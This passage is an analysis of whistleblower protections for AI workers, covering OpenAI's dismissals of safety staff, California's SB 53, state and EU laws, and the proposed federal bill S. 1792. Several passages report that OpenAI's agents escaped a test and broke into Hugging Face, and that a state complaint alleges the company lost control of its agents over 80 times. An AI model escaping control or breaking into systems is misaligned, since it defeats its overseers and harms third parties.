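Two disputes at OpenAI raised doubts about how much its policy protects people. In January 2026 the company dismissed a senior safety executive weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised concerns about child safety. OpenAI said the dismissal had nothing to do with those concerns and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee. She denies the accusation. Sayidali and colleagues point out that almost nobody can prove whether the dismissal was retaliation, which may discourage her former colleagues from speaking.

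On 1 October OpenAI announced that it had parted ways with three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company said they had mishandled information "outside established company procedures", according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026). The three replied in a public letter a week later. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI then called their conduct a "breach of trust" and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The company did not give details.

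Each researcher has given a different account of what happened:

- Korbak had been a point of contact for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. OpenAI had brought it in to investigate how the company's AI agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. He said OpenAI told him the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job.
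- Wang said she accidentally opened an executive's email, which she could still reach because of a company IT error, and reported it within minutes.
- Balesni had been working with other companies on a commitment to keep AI reasoning comprehensible to people. He said OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. According to the letter, he removed sensitive details from material before sharing it.

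Alex Turner, Amber Scorah and Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, note that the dismissals came two days after OpenAI's president signed a White House accord that included a commitment to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. They see the dismissals as evidence that companies cannot be left to police themselves. Their suspicion is understandable, but they campaign for whistleblowers, and the timing does not establish a motive. Companies do sometimes have to dismiss people who mishandle secrets, and OpenAI could settle part of the dispute by letting someone independent examine its evidence.

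The researchers believe all their contact with outsiders was part of their jobs, and they do not describe themselves as having gone outside the rules to blow the whistle. That makes the case more worrying for colleagues, who may now be unsure what they can tell an evaluator their employer invited in. OpenAI's policy protects reports to public authorities, but METR is not one. The second request in the 2024 letter would have covered this gap by adding an independent organisation to the recipients.

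### When the wrongdoer is a government customer

The signers of the 2024 letter wanted to watch their companies because no government was doing so effectively, and they saw better government oversight as part of the solution. In response, five senators asked in a letter from the Office of Senator Schatz whether OpenAI would let government agencies test its next model before release. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) reported that after the October dismissals, 20 House Democrats asked Altman to protect whistleblowers and keep a model paused until independent oversight existed.

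Government is a sensible recipient for a warning about a dangerous model, but a less obvious one when an agency is misusing a model that works well. Suppose an OpenAI engineer finds that officials are using the company's model to track a journalist. OpenAI has not hidden any danger, and the officials may have broken their contract with it. Some of the people the engineer could tell work for the same government as those officials.

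The first request would still help. Describing the tracking in public would embarrass OpenAI as well as the agency, so a non-disparagement clause could forbid it. Protecting earned equity also helps, whoever the wrongdoer is, because a company might otherwise threaten it to please a valuable customer. But the request covers only criticism. Kokotajlo kept his right to criticise OpenAI but could not reveal confidential information, so an engineer in his position could not describe the searches.

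The value of the second request depends on who receives the report. A board can enforce the contract or stop supplying the agency, much as Microsoft disabled services for an Israeli military unit. But it also has to consider the revenue it could lose and, after Anthropic's experience, whether the company might be blacklisted. Some directors have close ties to government. OpenAI (2024) announced that Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led the National Security Agency (NSA) until that February, had joined the board's safety committee. He would understand a report about NSA surveillance better than most directors, but an employee might hesitate to send him one.

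Reporting to regulators requires the most trust in government. A federal regulator of AI companies would normally answer to the same president as the agency, and might have no power over how another agency uses AI. An independent organisation avoids this problem, so it would be even more useful here than for reports about a company, although it could not lawfully receive classified details. The reporter would also need to stay anonymous to both the employer and the agency, and the agency may be able to check who opened the log even if the employer cannot identify the reporter.

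The third request lets employees speak to the public, so it does not depend on a trustworthy official. But its exception protects the company's trade secrets and intellectual property. The letter does not cover a customer's confidential data, such as the agency's searches, or state secrets. A company could promise not to punish an engineer for revealing classified searches, but the government could still prosecute the engineer or withdraw their clearance.

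On unclassified systems, the fourth request would help most, since the engineer could eventually publish the evidence even if every official ignored it. Its weakness is that once an adequate process existed, the engineer would have to use it first, and a report to the wrong official could give the agency time to delete its logs.

The 2024 letter would let employees go public when no adequate process exists or when the process has failed. A European Union rule, described in the European appendix to OpenAI's policy, deals better with cases where an employee has good reason to distrust the recipient of a report from the beginning. It may protect a person who goes to the media if they reasonably believe that the authority would expose them to retaliation, or that someone might conceal or destroy the evidence. OpenAI's policy has no similar exception for its American staff.

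If the engineer distrusts one agency, they could still go to Congress, which OpenAI's policy allows, or to a state official who does not answer to the president. The policy mentions the California attorney general's hotline, though a state has limited power to investigate a federal agency. The letter's second request would work better for concerns about a government customer if it named recipients outside the executive branch instead of just "regulators".

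OpenAI's current policy fits this case better than Anthropic's. OpenAI counts misuse and harm to third parties as safety concerns, so the engineer could report the tracking internally. The compliance team might then decide that continuing to serve the agency was a business decision made by the right people. Anthropic's published procedure covers breaches of the company's own safety policy, not what a customer does.

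An employer's promises also do not bind its customer. Even if OpenAI had accepted all four requests, the agency might still be able to remove the engineer from the project.

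## What do SB 53 and other AI laws in force protect?

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, has applied since 1 January 2026 to companies that train the most powerful AI models. Most of it concerns the safety plans these companies must publish and the accidents they must report. Its whistleblower rules, in sections 1107 to 1107.2 of the state's Labor Code, work alongside an older section, 1102.5, that protects employees in every industry. Together they protect any employee who reports a breach of the law, including SB 53 itself, but they protect reports of a catastrophic danger that breaks no law only when the employee has certain safety duties.

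### Reporting a broken law

The older section protects public and private employees who report a violation of any federal, state or local law, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), a legal research group's comments on a state report. They may report to a government or law enforcement agency, someone with authority over them, or a colleague who can investigate or correct the problem. They need only reasonable cause to believe that someone broke the law.

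The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) created new legal duties for "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. A "large" frontier developer also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, counting its affiliates. Large developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident puts someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. They also may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

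Suppose a large developer's framework promises a certain test before each release, and an accountant learns that the company skipped it. In 2025 this might have been only a broken promise, but it now violates state law, and the accountant may report it. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* treats this wider range of reportable breaches as the Act's major success. It is also the easiest part of the Act to use, because any employee can report a breach without having to predict a disaster.

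In January 2026 the institute could name only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known frontier developers, and only OpenAI as a large one, though Anthropic had already told legislators that the bill would govern it. The list has probably grown since then. Firms such as Palantir and Deloitte, which build on other companies' models or maintain them, have none of these duties unless they train a model that large themselves, but section 1102.5 still covers their employees in California.

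### Reporting a danger that breaks no law

The second level of protection applies only to a "covered employee", meaning an employee responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. This person may report that the developer's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety, even if the company has obeyed every law. The danger must come from a catastrophic risk. SB 53 defines that as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does one of these things:

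- gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- escapes the control of its developer or user.

A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

Federal law lets officials and contractors' employees report a substantial and specific danger without estimating how many people it might kill. The Institute for Law & AI objects that SB 53 apparently does not cover a risk of 49 deaths. It also criticises the requirement that the harm come from a single incident, because a model that threatened hundreds of people at different times and in different ways might never cause one incident large enough to count. This gap is serious because an AI model can repeat the same mistake across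 millions of separate conversations.

It is also unclear who is a covered employee. The Labor Code's list of critical safety incidents includes the theft of a model's weights if it leads to a loss of property, so the institute thinks a court could decide that anyone who works on information security is covered. A narrower reading would protect only the safety team, or only the part of it that deals with catastrophic risk. The cleared safety researchers OpenAI has promised to keep "in the loop" at the Defense Department would probably qualify. An engineer who helps officials use the model might not, although that engineer could see much more of what the officials do.

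Some criticism of the Act goes too far. Covered employees may report a danger before anyone is hurt. A long investigation by the San Francisco Public Press concluded that they mostly have protection only after someone has been hurt, because three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm, but the list of incidents determines which employees are covered, not what they may report. *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (Luskin, 2025) argues that employees would have to show more than a good faith belief. That is true, since the belief must also be reasonable, but they don't have to prove that the disaster would have happened. The main difficulty is that an employee worried about their job must first judge whether a new kind of risk could pass a very high threshold.

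### Recipients, courts and a small fine

Outside the company, a covered employee may take this kind of warning to a federal authority or California's Attorney General. Inside it, they may tell someone they report to, or a fellow covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. The Act does not define "federal authority". Luskin and the institute doubt whether the term includes a member of Congress, who can receive disclosures under the federal contractor laws. The Act does not protect disclosures to the press, even when the danger is imminent.

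Large developers must also provide a way for covered employees to report anonymously inside the company. The company has to send the employee a monthly update and share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors every quarter. If a report accuses an officer or director, the company doesn't have to share it with that person.

Employees need only good faith to use the anonymous reporting channel, but SB 53's ban on retaliation requires reasonable cause. Someone sincere but careless could therefore use the channel properly and still have no claim under the Act if the company identifies and dismisses them. The Act does not forbid companies to look for whoever wrote an anonymous report, and that person may be easy to find when only a few people knew about the problem.

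Covered employees may use the Attorney General's existing whistleblower hotline, and the state must keep a caller's identity confidential during the initial review, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). Covered employees' reports are also exempt from the state's public records law. The institute's further complaint that reports to the state carry no guarantee of confidentiality is therefore not quite right, although the hotline's confidentiality rule may not last beyond the initial review.

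If a company punishes a covered employee, the burden of proof shifts to the company in the same two steps as for a federal contractor's employee. The main advantage for a covered employee is being able to ask a California court for a temporary order straight away, while a contractor's employee may have to wait 210 days to reach a federal judge. The court must consider whether refusing the order would discourage colleagues from speaking up, and the order stays in force during an appeal.

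Other remedies are less clear. The court may award lawyers' fees, but Luskin notes that SB 53 does not specify back pay or damages, and that it allows arbitration agreements. SB 53 also left the existing fine for retaliation at $10,000. A company with $500 million in yearly revenue takes in that much about every ten and a half minutes, so the possible cost of a lawsuit is a much stronger deterrent.

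### How the bill lost its contractors

California nearly had a broader law. In 2024 Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an earlier bill by the same senator, Scott Wiener, which would have protected contractors, advisers and board members. Newsom then sought advice from experts, who suggested in a June 2025 report that whistleblowers be protected when they report a wider range of risks, not only lawbreaking. SB 53 at first covered contractors too, but amendments in early September, days before the final votes, limited the new protection to covered employees. The committee's analysis lists this among changes made "to address opposition concerns" and notes that it excluded auditors and red-teamers, who attack a model to find its weaknesses.

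*California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) argues that industry lobbying weakened the bill. Wiener told the San Francisco Public Press that he could not remember the details of the late amendments, and his office would not name the people involved. Anthropic, which supported the bill, had given what Wiener's spokesman called "technical assistance". Nobody has shown which company or group asked for which change.

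The narrower design has defenders, including Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, a youth-led group that co-sponsored the bill. Gandhi said that giving these protections to too many people might lead to more unfair use of them, and that companies had a legitimate fear of losing trade secrets. Three business associations argued that existing law already set a clear standard by protecting people who report illegal acts, while researchers in a new field will often disagree about what is dangerous. A company might then be unable to discipline an employee who had simply lost a technical argument.

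The trade secrets argument is weak for reports to the Attorney General, because the public cannot obtain those reports and the state must weigh the risk to trade secrets before sharing them. The business groups have a better point about clarity, but federal officials have been able to report a "substantial and specific danger" since 1978, and courts have been able to interpret the phrase. Neither argument explains why a self-employed red-teamer should have less protection than an employee who works alongside them. The red-teamer may know more about the model's dangers, and the company can end their work by not renewing a contract.

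### When the customer is the federal government

SB 53 barely covers misuse by a government customer, and one provision makes reporting harder. The September amendments excluded risks from "lawful activity of the federal government" when defining catastrophic risk. Luskin compares this with the atomic bomb tests in Nevada, which were lawful but harmed people's health. A closer example is Anthropic's fear that Claude was not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. If a safety researcher at a frontier developer raised the same concern about a lawful weapon, SB 53 probably would not protect the warning because of this exclusion, however many people the weapon might kill. If the employer held a defence contract, the researcher might be better protected under the federal contractor law, which does not exclude dangers from lawful government activity.

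A narrower exclusion could have kept California out of federal decisions while still protecting the person who reports a danger. California may have had a good constitutional reason to be careful, because a state cannot control federal operations. But protecting an engineer who warns a federal authority about a weapon does not give the state control over the weapon.

The other obstacle is the list of harms. When officials use a model to track a journalist, the model is following human instructions, and probably nobody is killed and no property is damaged. Wrongly denying benefits doesn't fit either. Michigan's fraud detector wrongly accused more than 34,000 people, who would have had to lose an average of about $29,000 for the total to reach $1 billion. Even then, a court would have to decide that the system had committed something like theft, without meaningful human oversight, in a single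 incident. The system also wasn't a frontier model.

For misuse that breaks the law, section 1102.5 is much more useful than the new rules. It does not require that the employer committed the violation or, unlike the federal contractor law, that the violation relate to a federal contract. An OpenAI engineer in San Francisco who reasonably believes that officials are tracking a journalist illegally could report it to a government agency, whether or not the engineer is a covered employee. However, state law cannot authorise anyone to reveal classified information, and courts have refused to apply some California employment laws on military bases where the federal government has sole jurisdiction. An engineer posted to a base might have to rely on federal law alone.

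Federal contracts can also override SB 53, which does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with the terms of a contract between a federal body and a frontier developer. A contract could require a developer to bar its staff from telling any state official about an agency's use of a model. The developer could then claim that SB 53's ban on such restrictions did not apply. An employee could reply that section 1102.5 is a separate law that still protects reports of illegal acts, and that a contract cannot remove the rights Congress gave contractors' staff. Neither argument would help someone protected only by SB 53's rule on catastrophic danger.

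### A recipient the president cannot dismiss

SB 53's most promising feature for reporting federal misuse of AI is that employees can go to California's elected Attorney General, who, unlike the inspectors general and the Justice Department, does not answer to the president. The Attorney General cannot order a federal agency to stop using a model, but can investigate the company that supplies it, demand documents and sue if the company has broken state law.

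SB 53 also allows the Attorney General to pass covered employees' reports to the federal government. The Attorney General must first "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security, but the law does not list the risk to the employee who made the report. A warning about a federal agency might therefore reach that agency's administration with enough detail to identify the source. The Attorney General could avoid this by keeping the report in California or removing those details. An employee would be wise to ask about these steps before naming anyone.

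An engineer who sees a California agency's benefits system rejecting people illegally may prefer to report it to a federal authority rather than to the state Attorney General, whose office usually represents state agencies in court. SB 53's exclusion for lawful government activity does not cover state agencies, but most complaints about benefits would still fall outside the law's list of harms.

### The first year

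There is no publicly known case of anyone using SB 53's new whistleblower rules in 2026, but employees could have used them without the public knowing, because their reports are confidential. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* requires the Attorney General to publish anonymised, combined information every year, starting in January 2027, about the reports the office has reviewed. The first publication may show whether there were any.

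The closest lawsuit relies on the older law, section 1102.5. Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer, sued the company in June 2026. Kim says xAI dismissed him after he repeatedly warned its leaders that its model, Grok, posed discrimination and public safety risks, according to the Daily Journal's *Former xAI engineer alleges retaliation over AI safety warnings* (2026). Blumenthal Nordrehaug Bhowmik De Blouw's *Former xAI Engineer Sues After Being Fired for Raising Grok Safety Concerns*, a law firm's account, says he was dismissed in September 2025, days before he was due to present his findings. SB 53 was not yet in force, so Kim will have to connect his warnings to a violation of law. SB 53 was meant to solve that problem for some of his colleagues.

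California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, has been investigating OpenAI over its agents' attack on Hugging Face. His office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) announced the subpoena in September, and the state sued in November. The state's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances. It accuses OpenAI of answering the state's demands with little more than public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. It also alleges that the company admitted it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

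These are the state's allegations, and the complaint does not include OpenAI's response. They show why an inside source would be valuable to Bonta's office. An engineer who foresaw the attack would have struggled to predict $1 billion in damage. But if OpenAI was ignoring its own published framework, any employee with reasonable cause to think so could have reported that as a breach of SB 53. The complaint quotes current and former OpenAI employees on the danger of losing control of AI, but it does not describe that warning as a report under the Act.

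SB 53 would also do little for the three researchers OpenAI dismissed in October if their dispute is only about what they told outside safety organisations, because the law does not protect disclosures to those organisations.

### New York and Illinois

Ziosi (2026) notes in *Trust but Verify* that New York and Illinois have followed California's approach to frontier AI. But the two states' general whistleblower laws protect more kinds of warning. The table compares both states with California and the European Union.

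| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-employed workers | Excluded | Included | Excluded if they run an independent business | Included |
| A danger that breaks no law | Covered employees only, above the catastrophic threshold | Any substantial and specific danger to the public | Any substantial and specific danger to the public or employees | Usually not, but a report can cover conduct that defeats a law's purpose |
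| A customer's wrongdoing | Included, if it breaks the law | Only if it is also the employer's activity | Only if it is also the employer's activity | Included, if the person met it through work |
| When the AI law starts | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 | In stages; whistleblower rules since August 2026 |

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025. The legislature's version had its own protection for employees and contractors, but the final law relies instead on section 740 of the state's Labor Law. That section, which New York broadened in 2022, protects current and former employees and many independent contractors if they reasonably believe that their employer's conduct breaks the law or poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even a danger to just one person.

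The RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, and section 740 will then cover reports that a developer has broken it. Before reporting to a public body, people must normally make a good faith effort to tell a supervisor. They can skip that step in some cases, for instance if they reasonably fear that the supervisor would destroy evidence.

Section 740 protects reports about an activity, policy or practice "of the employer", which limits its use for government AI. A vendor's engineer in New York who sees an agency misusing a model would have to argue that the vendor was taking part, perhaps by continuing to run the system after learning of the abuse. An engineer in California would not have to argue this under section 1102.5.

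Illinois passed its frontier AI bill, SB 315, in 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares its whistleblower rules with California's, including the notice to covered employees and the anonymous internal channel. The bill also requires independent audits, which California dropped from SB 53, and gives developers 72 hours, instead of California's 15 days, to report most critical safety incidents. A comparison of frontier AI laws by METR (2026) suggests that the bill takes effect in January 2027, with audits a year later. Auditors who find that a developer has hidden a problem would have a formal role that red-teamers in California lack, but a right to inspect a company does not protect them from losing its business.

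Since January 2025, Illinois's general Whistleblower Act has protected employees who report a substantial and specific danger in good faith. Like New York's section, it concerns the employer's own conduct. Of the three states, California therefore has the strictest test for reporting a danger that breaks no law, but its text is the most useful to an employee who sees a customer acting illegally.

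### Europe's wider circle

European law comes closest to covering everyone who works around a government AI system. The European Union's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 requires member states to protect employees, self-employed people, shareholders, managers, volunteers and anyone who works under the supervision of contractors, subcontractors or suppliers. It also covers people who have left, some job applicants, and colleagues and relatives who might suffer for the report. SB 53's own rules do not cover relatives, as the Institute for Law & AI points out, but section 1102.5 forbids employers to punish an employee for being a whistleblower's relative. The gap could still matter if one member of a couple at the same AI company reports a danger that breaks no law.

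The Directive explicitly covers breaches in "another organisation" with which a person is or was in contact through work. A self-employed tester at a benefits agency and an engineer at the firm that maintains the system could both report the agency's breach. If either were later penalized at work, the employer or client would have to prove it had other, justified reasons. Unlike in the United States, the reporter does not first have to show that the report contributed to the penalty.

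The breach must fall within certain areas of EU law, such as public procurement, product safety or data protection. The EU's AI Act added AI to these areas, and since 2 August 2026 the Directive has protected people who report breaches of that Act. The European Commission opened an online tool for such reports in November 2025, nine months before this protection began, so anyone who used it before then had to rely on secrecy or other laws.

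The AI Act regulates many government uses of AI that SB 53 does not cover. Its high-risk category includes systems that help public authorities decide who gets essential benefits, as well as many police and migration systems. It also bans some practices, including building facial recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting images of faces from the internet or security cameras. An engineer who saw a police force doing that could report it without having to show that it risked deaths. In 2025, the Commission proposed postponing the main duties for high-risk systems, to as late as December 2027 for benefits systems. Nobody can report a breach of a duty until it applies, although a wrongful automated denial of benefits may already break data protection law.

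People can report inside their organisation or directly to a public authority, which normally has three months to respond, or six in justified cases. They may go public if nobody takes appropriate action. They may also go public immediately if they have reasonable grounds to believe that there is an imminent danger to the public or that an authority is working with the wrongdoer. No American law in this comparison gives private employees a similar general route to the press.

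In practice, protection depends on each country's own legislation. In March 2025, the EU's Court of Justice fined Germany and four other countries for failing to pass the necessary laws on time. An engineer employed in San Francisco would normally depend on California law, even if the agency using the model were in Paris.

The largest gap is national security, which EU treaties leave to the member states. The Directive does not override national rules on classified information, and it excludes defence and security procurement unless other EU law covers it. The AI Act does not apply to systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. A contractor's engineer could therefore report a police force's illegal face database under EU law, but would have to rely on national law if an intelligence service had built the same database.

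## What would the proposed federal bills change?

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (S. 1792) would protect workers at almost any private firm who report certain kinds of wrongdoing or danger involving AI. It would come closer than any existing federal law to covering a vendor's engineer who sees an agency misuse a model. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats, and Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced a matching bill in the House.

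### What a worker could report

The bill covers current and former employees and independent contractors. They could report an "AI security vulnerability", a lapse that might let someone steal or otherwise obtain AI comparable to the best available at the time. For example, an engineer at a hosting company could report finding a state-of-the-art model's weights protected by a weak password. Many agencies use older models, and a lapse that exposed one of those might not count.

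The "AI violation" is more important for government misuse. It covers any breach of federal law "related to or committed during the development, deployment, or use" of AI, and any failure to respond appropriately when AI creates a substantial and specific danger to national security or to people's health or safety. A worker would need only a reasonable belief that either had happened.

S. 1792 would cover a wider range of subjects than existing law. The federal contractor laws mostly require a breach to relate to a contract or grant, and their danger standard does not mention national security. For dangers that break no law, California's SB 53 requires a catastrophic risk and excludes lawful federal activity. S. 1792 has none of these limits, so a researcher who thought a lawful weapon was too unreliable to use could report it without predicting how many people it might kill. OnLabor's *The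 Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers* also notes that the bill is not confined to frontier developers, or even to AI companies.

In other respects the bill is narrower than the contractor laws, because it leaves out gross waste, gross mismanagement and abuse of authority. An engineer who reported that an agency had bought 50,000 chatbot licences and used 300 would still have to rely on the contractor laws for protection.

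The wording about a failure to respond could also weaken workers' protection. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a set of amendments proposed by two non-profits, call it unprecedented in federal whistleblower law. They argue that the worker would have to show both that there was a danger and that the response was inadequate, while the employer could cite any response, even a cosmetic one, as a defence. They want Congress to delete the phrase and protect reports of the danger itself, as the law for officials does.

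The burden may be lighter than they fear, because a reasonable belief is enough for both parts. But the phrase could give the weakest protection to the earliest warnings, which are usually the most useful. An engineer who spots a danger on Monday and tells a manager on Tuesday may not be able to point to a failure to respond, because nobody has had a chance to respond.

### When an agency breaks the law with a working model

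Suppose officials use a model to track a journalist illegally, and an engineer at the firm that runs the system sees the searches. The bill covers a breach of federal law committed during the "use" of AI and does not specify who must have committed it, so on a plain reading the agency's breach counts. The engineer would not have to connect the breach to a federal contract or, as New York's law requires, argue that the employer had taken part.

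The definitions give this reading some support. An "artificial system" includes AI integrated into an "agency business process", a phrase that also appears in a 2022 law on federal agencies' own use of AI. The drafters may have copied a convenient definition, so the phrase is weak evidence of what they intended. Grassley has presented the bill as protection for people working in AI, and a court might infer that Congress was thinking about misconduct by companies. But judges usually start with the wording, and nothing in this wording exempts the government.

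The same definition excludes common commercial products with AI embedded in them, "such as a word processor or map navigation system". Microsoft's Copilot often runs inside office software, so an employer could argue that an agency's misuse of it falls outside the bill. The worker could answer that the bill separately defines AI to include machine learning techniques, whatever product contains them.

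A larger gap is that the bill covers only breaches of federal law. An engineer who saw a state agency's software rejecting claims illegally would have to find a federal rule that the state had also broken. Gitau and colleagues propose adding breaches of state laws that relate to AI, since states are passing such laws faster than Congress. Even that change would leave out a benefits agency's breaches of its own eligibility rules, because those rules apply whether a person or a machine decides the claim.

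The engineer would also need grounds for believing the searches were unlawful, and the log may not show whether officials had a warrant. The bill would still protect the engineer after a reasonable mistake. However, a search that was legal but plainly abusive would not breach federal law, so the engineer would have to show that it posed a serious danger.

### The agency is not the employer

The bill bans reprisal by an "employer", which it defines as a person or firm that pays the worker for the work. An engineer at an integrator is employed by the integrator under this definition, because the agency pays the integrator but not the engineer. The bill would therefore not stop the agency from cancelling the contract, declining to renew it or keeping the engineer out of its buildings. The integrator could not bring a claim over its own treatment either, because the bill protects individuals.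 For the same reason, Anthropic would have had no claim under the bill when the Defense Department labelled the company a supply chain risk.

Pressure on the firm can easily reach the worker. If an agency ends a contract after an engineer's disclosure, the firm may dismiss everyone who worked on that contract and truthfully blame the lost revenue. The engineer would have to show that the disclosure contributed to the dismissal, even though colleagues who had said nothing lost their jobs too.

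S. 1792 improves on the contractor laws in cases where an official orders a reprisal. Those laws excuse a firm that obeys a non-discretionary directive within the official's authority. S. 4631, the pending contractor bill, would remove that exception, and S. 1792 does not include one. Under S. 1792, a firm could still argue that it dismissed the engineer because it had to obey the agency, not because of the report, but it could not rely on a statutory exception.

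S. 1792 also has no intelligence exclusion. It would cover contractor employees working for the FBI's intelligence branch, whom current laws appear to leave unprotected, and staff at the NSA's suppliers, who cannot now take most reprisal cases to court. Their claims could still fail if their clearances were withdrawn, because the bill does not address the rulings that stop judges from examining clearance decisions.

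Defining the employer as whoever pays the worker also causes problems outside government. Independent evaluation organisations often test a laboratory's model through an unpaid partnership. Gitau and colleagues point out that researchers at these organisations may see that the laboratory has reported only the flattering results, but the bill would not forbid the laboratory from punishing them because it does not employ them. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which protects people who report fraud at listed companies, had a similar problem. The Labor Department dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases, many because the worker was employed by a private subsidiary, and Congress had to amend the law in 2010.

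Gitau and colleagues would extend the ban on retaliation to any entity that can influence a person's work for the developer under a written contract. Their proposal, written with AI laboratories in mind, would probably not cover federal agencies, because courts presume that a "person" in a statute does not include the government unless Congress indicates otherwise. Congress would have to name agencies in the statute to stop them from retaliating against a vendor's staff.

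### Regulators, prosecutors and Congress

A worker could report misconduct to an appropriate regulatory official, the Attorney General, a regulatory or law enforcement agency, or any member or committee of Congress. Within the firm, the worker could report to a supervisor or to anyone they reasonably believe can investigate or deal with the misconduct.

The bill's list of recipients suits reports about companies, because a regulator or prosecutor can investigate from outside if an AI developer lies about its safety tests. The list is less suitable for reports about a federal agency, because Congress is the only listed recipient clearly outside the executive branch. A state attorney general's office might also qualify as a law enforcement agency, since the bill does not say the agency must be federal. Gitau and colleagues want the bill to name state regulators and attorneys general, which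 would settle the question.

The contractor laws protect reports to inspectors general, GAO and the officials who manage the contract, but the bill names none of them. Many inspector general offices employ criminal investigators, however, and may count as law enforcement agencies. An engineer at a federal contractor could try to use both the bill and the contractor laws, and would be safest reporting to someone named in both, such as a member of Congress.

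A worker who asked a partner firm what an agency was doing would remain unprotected, because the bill covers internal reports only when the recipient works for the same employer. The bill covers people who assist an official investigation, but it would not clearly protect a worker who helped a colleague prepare a disclosure. This is a problem for government AI, where one person may see a search and another may know the reason for it. Gitau and colleagues would add protection for such help, and for refusing an order that the worker reasonably believes would break the law.

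The bills would not protect workers who go to the press. Gitau and colleagues would allow public disclosure when earlier reports have brought no adequate action within a reasonable time, when the danger is imminent and serious, or when the worker reasonably believes that official channels would be futile or lead to reprisal or the concealment of evidence. The third condition fits government misuse best, because the official who receives a report may be able to delete the logs. Their proposal excludes classified information, so it would not have helped Edward Snowden.

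### Only "lawful" acts

The bill protects a worker who provides information through a "lawful act". A confidentiality agreement with an employer should not make a report unlawful, because under the bill no contract can waive the worker's rights. But a worker who emailed classified search records to a senator's ordinary office account would probably be committing an offence under secrecy law, and could lose the bill's protection even though the senator was a permitted recipient.

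S. 1792 does not explain how a worker with classified evidence should proceed. The worker could also use the 1998 law on urgent concerns, which offers a lawful route through an inspector general to the intelligence committees but no remedy for reprisal. S. 1792 would provide that remedy if the evidence reached the committees lawfully. Its protection for the initial report to the inspector general is less certain, because it depends on whether an inspector general's office counts as a law enforcement agency. The 1998 route also covers only intelligence activities. A worker reporting a misused model on an army supply network might do better to give Congress an unclassified outline and let cleared staff ask for the rest.

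Congress could remove much of the doubt with a short clause that lists inspectors general as recipients and states that a classified disclosure through an authorised channel is lawful. The clause would not have to allow anyone to make classified information public.

### The Labor Department and the courts

A worker who suffered a reprisal would complain to the Secretary of Labor, through the procedure that already protects airline workers who report safety problems. This has an advantage over the contractor laws, under which the head of the agency whose contract is in question makes the first decision. The Labor Secretary also answers to the president, but would rarely judge a dispute about the Labor Department's own contractor.

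The burden of proof would be the same as for a federal contractor's employee. The department must notify the employer of the complaint, so a worker could not pursue a case anonymously.

If the department did not reach a final decision within 180 days, the worker could sue in federal court, where either side could ask for a jury. An engineer dismissed on 4 January 2027 who complained on 1 February could sue at the beginning of August, about a month sooner than under the contractor laws. But if the department rejected the complaint within the 180 days, the engineer could no longer seek a jury trial this way and could only ask an appeals court to review the decision. Under the contractor laws, an employee can still file a new case in court after the agency has refused relief.

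The bill lets a worker sue up to six years after the reprisal or three years after learning the important facts, with an absolute limit of ten years. Gitau and colleagues reasonably read this as whichever of the first two dates is later. However, the worker must first complain to the Labor Department, and the airline procedure allows only 90 days to do so. Unless Congress set a different limit, the engineer in the example might have to complain by 4 April 2027 or lose the right to sue.

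A worker who won would get their job back with the same seniority, double back pay with interest, and compensation that includes lawyers' and expert witnesses' fees. Gitau and colleagues also want a way to keep workers in their jobs while a case continues. The airline procedure may partly do this, since it allows the Labor Department to order reinstatement after a preliminary finding in the worker's favor.

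The bill contains no fine. Gitau and colleagues suggest one of up to 1 percent of a company's worldwide annual revenue for each violation, or up to $50 million for a firm with revenue of $5 billion. They would also make deliberate retaliation a crime for the managers responsible. They want a presumption of retaliation whenever an employer acts against someone within 90 days of a report, as California law already provides. Because government AI contracts change quickly, that presumption might do more for workers than the fine, since a firm that had just lost a customer would have to explain why it dismissed the person who had recently complained.

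### Silence, unpaid testers and equity

Sayidali and colleagues call S. 1792 the strongest proposal so far, but argue that it and the similar bills have three weaknesses. The bills do not stop companies from writing agreements that frighten people into silence, they protect only paid workers, and they leave unclear whether a worker could recover lost shares.

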